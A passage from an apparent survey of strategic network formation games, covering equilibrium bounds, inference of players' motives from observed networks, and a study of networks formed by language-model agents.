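The set of allowed changes matters even more here than in the distance games. If players can add or drop only one link at a time, an outsider can never complete a triangle in one move. A network of one triangle and many outsiders is then stable however small the link cost α is, and the ratio is n/3 for every α < 1. Allowing two changes at once restores the limit for α < 1/2.

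### Building under threat of attack

*Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization* (Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2015) models players who buy links and can also pay for immunity. An attacker then infects one player. The infection spreads through linked players who aren't immune and destroys them all. Each survivor's payoff is the number of players they can still reach, counting themselves, minus what they spent.

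The original paper showed that welfare is n² − O(n^(5/3)) in every non-trivial equilibrium, meaning one with at least one link and one immune player, when the attacker either strikes at random or destroys as many players as possible. *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, 2025) improved this to n² − O(n) and proved the same bound for an attacker who tries to minimize the survivors' welfare.

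The improvement is barely visible in the welfare ratio, since both bounds approach the optimum as n grows. For a million players, ignoring constants, n^(5/3) is only 1% of n². But Doubez and colleagues point out that the n² comes from giving players 1 for everyone they reach. If players instead lost 1 for everyone they couldn't reach, the best network would have a cost of order n. The old bound would then allow a cost ratio of order n^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million players, while the new bound limits it to a constant.

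When the attacker minimizes welfare, large non-trivial equilibria are connected, and an attack destroys only one player, whose loss doesn't disconnect the other n − 1. Since there are at most 2n − 4 links, total spending on links and immunity grows only in proportion to n.

The exclusion of trivial equilibria is essential, because the empty network can again be an equilibrium and its welfare is at most n.

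An attacker who does not aim for the lowest welfare can do more harm than one who does. Doubez and colleagues constructed a rule for choosing targets under which nine players form a connected group and everybody else stays alone, when a link and immunity each cost 6. Without the attacker, a lone player would gain by paying 6 to reach the nine others, but the rule makes this unattractive. Welfare is then only of order n, because the attacker deters links before any attack takes place.

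### The bounds side by side

The symbol α has slightly different meanings across the table. When links require consent, both ends pay α, so a link costs 2α in total. When links have lengths, α is the price per unit of length, and for timed links it is the price per time step. A price of 1/2 is high in the clustering game, where a player's benefit is at most 1, but negligible in a sum game with many players. "Nash" means that one player may make any change to their own purchases.

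| Model | Stability concept | Measure | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum game (reference) | Nash | Cost ratio | At most 2^O(√log n), and constant except for α near n |
| Max game (reference) | Nash | Cost ratio | 2^Θ(√log n) at α = 1, at most 3 above α = 19 |
| Sum game with consent | Pairwise stability | Cost ratio | Θ(√α) up to α = n, Θ(n/√α) from n to n² |
| Max game with consent | Pairwise stability | Cost ratio | Θ(n/(α+1)) up to α = n, at most 2 above |
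| Swaps, sum of distances | One swap by either end | Diameter | At most 2^O(√log n), exactly 2 for trees with three or more players |
| Swaps, farthest distance | One swap or deletion by either end | Diameter | Can reach order √n, at most 3 for trees |
| Sum game with consent, trees only, α up to n | Pairwise stability plus swaps | Cost ratio | Θ(log α) |
| Sum game with consent, trees only | Coalitions of up to three | Cost ratio | Constant |
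| Consent, arbitrary lengths | Coalitions of any size | Cost ratio | Between α + 1 and 2(α + 1) |
| Consent, metric lengths, α up to n | Coalitions of any size | Cost ratio | Θ(√α) |
| One buyer, metric lengths | Nash | Cost ratio | (α + 2)/2 |
| Sum game, sight of k steps, α up to n | Changes that help in every network the player considers possible | Cost ratio | At least order n/k for small k, same as full sight for k above order √α |
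| Timed links | Nash | Cost ratio | At most 4/3 below α = 2, at least about α/4 + 1/2 for large n above |
| Greedy routing in a plane, links usable by both ends | Nash | Ratio of link numbers | Between 1.75 and 1.8 |
| Clustering | Nash, without trivial equilibria | Welfare ratio | Independent of n below α = 1/2, order n for fixed α from 1/2 to below 1 |
| Attack and immunity, three standard attackers | Nash, without trivial equilibria | Welfare | n² − O(n) |

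## What an equilibrium network reveals about its builders

The results so far start from the players' payoffs and derive the networks they build. One can also start from a finished network and try to infer what its builders wanted. The argument is that if all players have already made their best choices, each link and each missing link reflects a preference. This is plausible but not a theorem, and its premises can fail.

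### Reasons, roles and motives

In an equilibrium network, we can write the reason for each link as an inequality. If u bought a link to v in the sum game, dropping it would add at least α to u's total distance. If u and v have no link, buying one would reduce either node's total distance by at most α. Random models of network growth don't provide such reasons. In Barabási and Albert's preferential attachment model, newcomers link to existing nodes at random, with a higher probability for nodes with more links, so only chance explains why a newcomer chose one well-connected node over another.

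Many equilibria also have simple shapes with easily named positions, such as the hub of a star or the core and periphery in Zeng's networks. But the max-game equilibria built from words are far more intricate.

Finally, an analyst can solve the inequalities for an unknown payoff. This reveals the players' motives only if the network is in equilibrium, the analyst knows the general form of the payoff, and only one motive fits the network.

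### Working back to the edge price

In the sum game, the edge price α is the unknown. Missing links set a lower limit on α, because players would have bought them at a lower price. Links that a player could drop without losing contact with anyone set an upper limit.

As shown earlier, the cycle of five is an equilibrium exactly when α is between 1 and 4, so the network alone can't narrow α further. A star gives a lower limit of 1 but no upper limit, because dropping any of its links would disconnect somebody. A complete network gives only an upper limit of 1, because it has no missing links.

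| Observed network | Who bought the links | Edge prices that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | Either end of each link | α ≤ 1 |
| Star | Either end of each link | α ≥ 1 |
| Line of five | The middle player bought two, their neighbours one each | α ≥ 4 |
| Cycle of four | Each player bought one | 1 ≤ α ≤ 2 |
| Cycle of four | Some player bought two | α = 1 |
| Cycle of five | Each player bought one | 1 ≤ α ≤ 4 |
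| Cycle of six | Anyone | None |
| Two hubs with three outer players each, and three connectors | Hubs and connectors | α = 8 |

The two rows for the cycle of four show why it matters who paid for each link. A player who bought two links could replace both with one link to the opposite player. This would save α and add one step to the player's total distance, so the player would switch whenever α is above 1. Most data on real networks record who is linked to whom, but not who paid.

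In these examples, the shapes that are easiest to describe narrow down the price α the least. A star is an equilibrium at α = 1 and also at α = 1,000,000. The 11-player network from the section on trees is an equilibrium only at α = 8, but it identifies a single price only because several changes to it exactly break even there.

A cycle of six players is not an equilibrium of the sum game at any link price α. A player could replace a link to a neighbour with one to the next player along, which costs nothing extra and reduces her total distance to the others by one step. An analyst who observed this cycle would have to conclude that its builders weren't playing the sum game or hadn't finished. But if links need consent and each end pays α, the cycle is stable for α between 2 and 6, because pairwise stability doesn't rule out profitable replacements. An analyst who knew that the builders were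 playing this version could infer that α lies in that range.

### Estimating motives from real networks

Real players may care about several things and differ from one another. Pagan and Dörfler (2019), in *Game theoretical inference of human behavior in social networks*, use a payoff that combines two possible motives:

payoff = a × influence + b × closure − c × (number of links the player sends).

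Links have a direction, and players choose whom they follow but not who follows them. Influence counts a player's followers, plus paths of two and three links that lead to the player, discounted by δ and δ². Closure counts how often one of the player's contacts links to another. A player with a positive b wants contacts who link to each other, while one with a negative b prefers contacts who don't know each other, because that makes the player useful as a broker.

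To estimate one player's weights, the method starts with candidate weights and computes what the player would gain from switching to each alternative set of links. In equilibrium, none of these gains is positive under the true weights. The method squares the positive gains, averages them over all alternatives, and finds the weights that minimize this average. It can estimate the weights only relative to the link cost c, because multiplying the whole payoff by ten would not change anybody's choices.

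Pagan and Dörfler applied this to marriages and business ties among 15 families in fifteenth-century Florence. The estimated b for the Medici was negative in both networks, which fits historians' accounts of the family as a broker. Pagan and Dörfler also studied 11 employees of an Australian bank branch, who had named the colleagues they would confide in. Managers tended to have a negative b and tellers a positive one. This may reflect opportunity more than taste, since a branch has few managers who could form a circle.

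In *An interpretable approach for social network formation among heterogeneous agents*, Yuan, Alabdulkareem and Pentland (2018) estimate each player's hidden traits rather than weights on network position. Player i benefits from a link to j on every trait where j has more than i, but incurs a coordination cost that grows with the difference between them on other traits. For example, a karate teacher and a student can both gain from a link if the teacher offers skill and the student offers willingness to learn.

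Researchers assumed that the observed networks were at or near pairwise stability, and searched for the traits that best explained which links exist. They used one artificial network and five real ones: a karate club, trade between 100 countries, phone contacts in a company, films, and the calls of 32,829 people in Andorra. In every network, a randomly chosen linked pair scored higher under the fitted payoffs than a randomly chosen unlinked pair at least 94% of the time.

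This figure overstates the evidence, because Yuan and colleagues measured it on the links they had used for fitting. In the karate club, the best fit used three traits for each of the 34 members, or 102 numbers to fit 78 links. A better test was whether the traits could predict facts that weren't in the network, such as a caller's phone type or usual location. The traits predicted most of these facts better than guessing, when tested on people whose answers weren't used to train the classifier. The search can also stop at a solution that is only locally best, so they ran it from many random starting points and kept the best result.

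Both of these studies fix a formula for the payoff in advance. Trivedi and Zha (2020), in *Learning Strategic Network Emergence Games*, instead train a neural network to learn it by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. This method requires step-by-step data on behaviour, but the data contain only the finished network, so they sampled random orders in which the links might have appeared. The network only grows in these invented histories, so they contain no examples of players cutting links.

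Trivedi and Zha could check the result directly in an artificial case. They trained five players to maximize the payoff of Yuan and colleagues, then estimated the payoff from the players' behaviour. The correlation between the true and learned payoffs averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across the five players.

The learned payoff also carried over to other players in the same network. Trivedi and Zha split the trade network into two groups of countries, learned the payoff from one group and used it to train players for the other. These players recovered 81% of the second group's links, compared with 87% when the payoff was learned from that group. For the film network, the figures were 53% and 63%.

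### Whether the players have reached equilibrium

Players may be unable to find their best choices. With 50 other players, each player has more than a quadrillion sets of links to consider. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding the best set in the sum game is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. When α is between 1 and 2, for example, a player who wants everybody within two steps with the fewest links must find the smallest set of others who, together with their neighbours, include everyone. This is the dominating set problem, which is known to be hard.

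In a large network, the analyst, like the player, has too many possible sets of links to compare. Pagan and Dörfler could check all 16,384 sets open to each Florentine family, but nobody could do that for 32,829 Andorrans. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by choosing a payoff in which the value of one link doesn't depend on any other, so each link can be judged separately. That payoff leaves out access to friends of friends, which is the main benefit of a link in the distance games.

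Both limits on the price in the cycle of five hold even if players only consider adding or dropping a single link. The conclusion that no price fits the cycle of six is less robust, because it requires players who also consider replacing links.

Players who always make best responses may never reach an equilibrium, even when one exists. *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation* (2012) gives a loop of six networks in the sum game, for α between 7 and 8, in which each player who moves makes a best response and the last move restores the first network. The max game has a loop of four networks for α between 1 and 2. The star is an equilibrium in both cases. The order of moves may matter, since the paper reports no success in constructing a loop in which only one player wants to move at each step.

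Best responses can also loop in other versions of the game. Bui-Xuan and colleagues found a loop in their game with timed links. Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner found loops when players can link only to others within two steps, and best responses can lead into one even from a tree. But if players start from a tree and can only swap links within a fixed distance, the process always ends after at most about n³ moves.

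Improving moves cannot loop if the game has a potential, a single number that falls with every such move. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (2025) shows that if each payoff is the sum of the values of small structures, such as triangles, a potential exists exactly when each structure is worth the same to every player who contributes an outgoing link to it.

Estimation methods can allow for some mistakes by players. In Trivedi and Zha's model, players choose better options more often, and a parameter λ controls how reliably they do so. This creates a new ambiguity, because doubling all payoffs and halving λ leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. An observer therefore can't tell whether players have strong preferences and choose less reliably or have weaker preferences and choose more reliably.

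### Whether the analyst knows what players value

A flexible enough payoff can explain any network. *Being Central on the Cheap* (Istrate and Bonchiş, 2022) studies players who want a central position and whose payoff falls very slightly with each link. It then adds the plausible assumption that each player has a target level of centrality and gains nothing by exceeding it. With this change, every network can be stable.

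For any network, the proof sets each player's target to the centrality that the player already has. Dropping a link would put the player below the target, and adding one would incur a cost with no benefit. The argument works for any measure of centrality that rises with each new link, including the number of contacts. If a player has three contacts, for example, the explanation is that the player wanted exactly three, which only restates the network as a claim about motives.

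An analyst who can see the same players in several stable networks can learn about their targets. Istrate and Bonchiş describe an algorithm that requests stable networks in which a given player is more central, and narrows that player's target down to within the effect of a single link. The algorithm requires at least one stable network in which the player reaches the target. Even then, the analyst cannot distinguish some targets, because a player who wants 2.3 contacts behaves exactly like one who wants 2.7.

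Many models also assume that all players have the same kind of payoff. *A network formation game for the emergence of hierarchies* calls this a potentially strong assumption for individuals in a society, but defends it as the simplest case to study first. Allowing players to differ is more realistic, but gives the analyst more parameters to fit to the same links.

The choice of data can change the inferred motive as much as the choice of payoff can. When Pagan and Dörfler combined the marriage and business networks, the Medici's estimated b changed from negative to positive, so a family that had appeared to be a broker now appeared to value a close circle. They interpret this as a real strategy, in which the Medici kept the two kinds of tie separate and gained support from the combination. But the estimate also depends on which ties the analyst counts as links and which direction the analyst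 gives them. A marriage link runs from the bride's family to the groom's, and a business link runs to the more prosperous family, whereas the model assumes that the family at the start of a link chose it.

Pagan and Dörfler's test on random networks is the clearest warning that a good fit to a strategic payoff isn't evidence of strategy. They applied their method to networks grown by preferential attachment, in which newcomers have no motives and pick contacts by a fixed random rule. The method still assigned them motives. Early newcomers appeared to like closed circles and returning links, and later ones appeared increasingly averse to both, although the rule never changed. Where several estimates fitted equally well, Pagan and Dörfler reported the one farthest from zero. They present the results as a strategic interpretation of random growth.

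### Whether only one motive fits

Even with the right payoff and a true equilibrium, different motives can produce the same network. Istrate and Bonchiş prove this for four types of player:

- Joiners gain from every new link.
- Loners lose from every new link.
- Insiders gain from links within their own connected group, but not from links to other groups.
- Minimalists gain only from a link to a group they can't yet reach.

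The names are informal labels for the paper's numbered types. In a stable network, the joiners, possibly with some insiders, form a fully linked core, and each minimalist has a single link, to a joiner. Loners stay alone, and the remaining insiders form fully linked groups of their own or stay alone.

If the network has such a core with players hanging from it, an observer can identify every hanging player as a minimalist and the core member at the other end of the link as a joiner. Other core members could be joiners or insiders, and an isolated player could be a loner or an insider. The observer also can't tell apart motives within a type. For example, a player who only counts contacts and a player who wants short distances to everyone are both joiners.

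A cycle of four players gives a smaller example. If a link needs both players' consent, the cycle is stable among players who want short distances and pay a price between 1 and 2 for each link. It is also stable among Istrate and Bonchiş's go-betweens, who want to lie on the shortest paths between others. Each go-between is on one of the two shortest paths between their neighbours. They would lose that position by cutting a link, and would not improve it by linking to the opposite player.

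This ambiguity matters if the analyst wants to predict how the network will change. If the link price falls below 1, players who want short distances will add both diagonals and complete the network, while the go-betweens will keep the cycle however low the price falls. Yuan and colleagues made a prediction of this kind when they lowered the coordination costs in their fitted model and found more links, shorter paths and more contact between dissimilar people. The prediction depends on the model having the right payoff, and a good fit to the original network doesn't establish that it does.

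Some parts of a payoff can't affect behaviour. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* shows that changing the value a player puts on structures that contain none of their own outgoing links doesn't change the player's choices. In Pagan and Dörfler's model, when δ = 0, a player's influence is just their number of followers. Players can't choose who follows them, so how much they value followers doesn't affect their choices.

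A single motive can also lead to very different networks. Pagan and Dörfler derived exact conditions for four shapes when all players have the same weights. With 50 players, δ = 0.5, c = 1, a = 2 and b = −0.3, their conditions make all four shapes Nash equilibria:

- the empty network;
- the star;
- the complete network;
- two groups of 25 with every link between the groups and none within them.

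The empty network is a Nash equilibrium for any weights, because sending a link to someone who has no links brings no benefit, so we can't infer anything about the weights from it. If pairs of players can coordinate, the complete network is the only remaining equilibrium.

The star reveals little more. Pagan and Dörfler conclude that players in a stable star aren't interested in a close circle. But for a = 2, their condition allows any b up to 0.25, which includes players who would mildly like one.

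More observations would help. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) estimates payoff weights for small games from a series of joint choices, assuming that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. Someone studying a network often has only one joint choice, the network itself.

Predicting links well doesn't settle the question either. Trivedi and Zha hid 20% of the links in three networks and tested how well several methods could find them. On the scale used above, where guessing scores 50%, their method scored 91% for trade, 82% for the company and 86% for a network of physicists who wrote papers together. SEAL, a predictor with no players or payoffs, scored 97%, 93% and 91%.

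### Equilibria that resemble social networks

Another way to support a proposed motive is to simulate players who have it and compare the resulting networks with real ones. Most real social networks have short distances, many triangles, and a few people with far more links than the rest. The star network in the sum game has short distances and a dominant hub, but no triangles.

Bilò, Friedrich and colleagues (2020), in *Selfish Creation of Social Networks*, obtain all three features by making the price of a link depend on how far apart the two players would be without it. Players still want short distances, and links still need consent. Linking to a friend of a friend is cheaper than linking to a stranger, so players have a reason to close triangles. In one setting, the price is 18 times the square of the distance, split equally between the two players. They pay 36 each if they would otherwise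 be two steps apart, and 144 each if they would be four steps apart. A link is most expensive when no other path connects the two players.

At each step of the simulations, a randomly chosen player made the best available change of one link, until nobody wanted to change anything. The table compares two resulting networks with samples of online social networks. Clustering is the players' average clustering coefficient, the measure from Brautbar and Kearns's game.

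| Network | Players | Links | Average distance | Most links of one player | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, price grows with the square of distance | 3,000 | 18,059 | 3.69 | 72 | 0.42 |
| Simulated, price grows with the cube of distance | 3,000 | 6,019 | 5.17 | 55 | 0.67 |
| Facebook sample | 4,039 | 88,234 | 3.69 | 1,045 | 0.62 |
| Advogato | 2,280 | 5,251 | 3.85 | 148 | 0.29 |
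| Hamsterster | 1,348 | 6,642 | 3.20 | 273 | 0.54 |

The simulated networks have similar distances and clustering to real ones, but their hubs are much smaller. The short distances are partly a result of the set-up, because Bilò and colleagues let the price grow with log n so that their upper limit on the diameter would match what researchers had observed in real networks.

The final network depends on the starting network as well as the players' motives. The players reached similar networks when they started from a cycle, a random tree or another sparse network with long distances, but very different ones when they started from a star. If they start from triangles that all share one hub, nobody changes anything, because that network is already stable. So equilibrium alone doesn't explain the realistic features, and an analyst who saw only the final network would have to guess the starting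 one.

This game can cycle too. With five players and suitable prices, one player can cut the link between players 3 and 5. Then 3 and 4 form a link, 3 and 5 restore theirs, and 3 cuts the link to 4. This restores the original network, and every step benefits whoever makes it. In the simulations, however, the process almost always ended in a stable network.

### Networks built by language models

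Researchers know exactly what instructions they gave a language model, but they can't look up what a Florentine family wanted. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let language-model agents form networks while the agents answered questions or debated. In the question task, each agent had only part of the evidence and needed information from others.

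A program decided which agents met. One agent then wrote a message to persuade the other to connect, and the other chose the strength of the connection, measured in tokens, rounds of communication and reasoning effort. Zhang and Krishnamurthy learned a rule for connection strength from these decisions. The rule represents what the receiving agent needs and what the sending agent offers as two lists of numbers, and predicts a stronger connection when the lists match more closely.

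They used the rule to predict each agent type's share of all communication over 100 steps, and compared the predictions with 50 simulated runs. The squared error, relative to the size of the actual values, was about 10% for a mix of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini and 13% for a mix of two Gemini models. A method could predict these shares for each type accurately without predicting individual links well.

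Zhang and Krishnamurthy call the learned rule a utility, but it describes the agents' decisions and was not shown to be a payoff that they maximize. The equilibrium in the theory is a point at which each type's share of communication stops changing, rather than a Nash equilibrium. The program also offered prominent types as partners more often, so part of the tendency for prominent agents to become more prominent came from the procedure, not from the agents' choices.

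The experiments show that a network can be misleading about its members, because the dominance of one type of agent doesn't by itself show whether a better model or a different prompt produced it. When the agents differed in capability, the stronger model usually became more influential. But when all agents ran on the same model and differed only in their prompts, those told to explain became more influential than those told to verify. They generally remained so even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model.

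The cause matters to anyone who wants to improve such a network. Zhang and Krishnamurthy weakened the connections from the dominant type to the other. This made answers somewhat more truthful when the dominant agents were less reliable than the others, but less truthful when they were more reliable.
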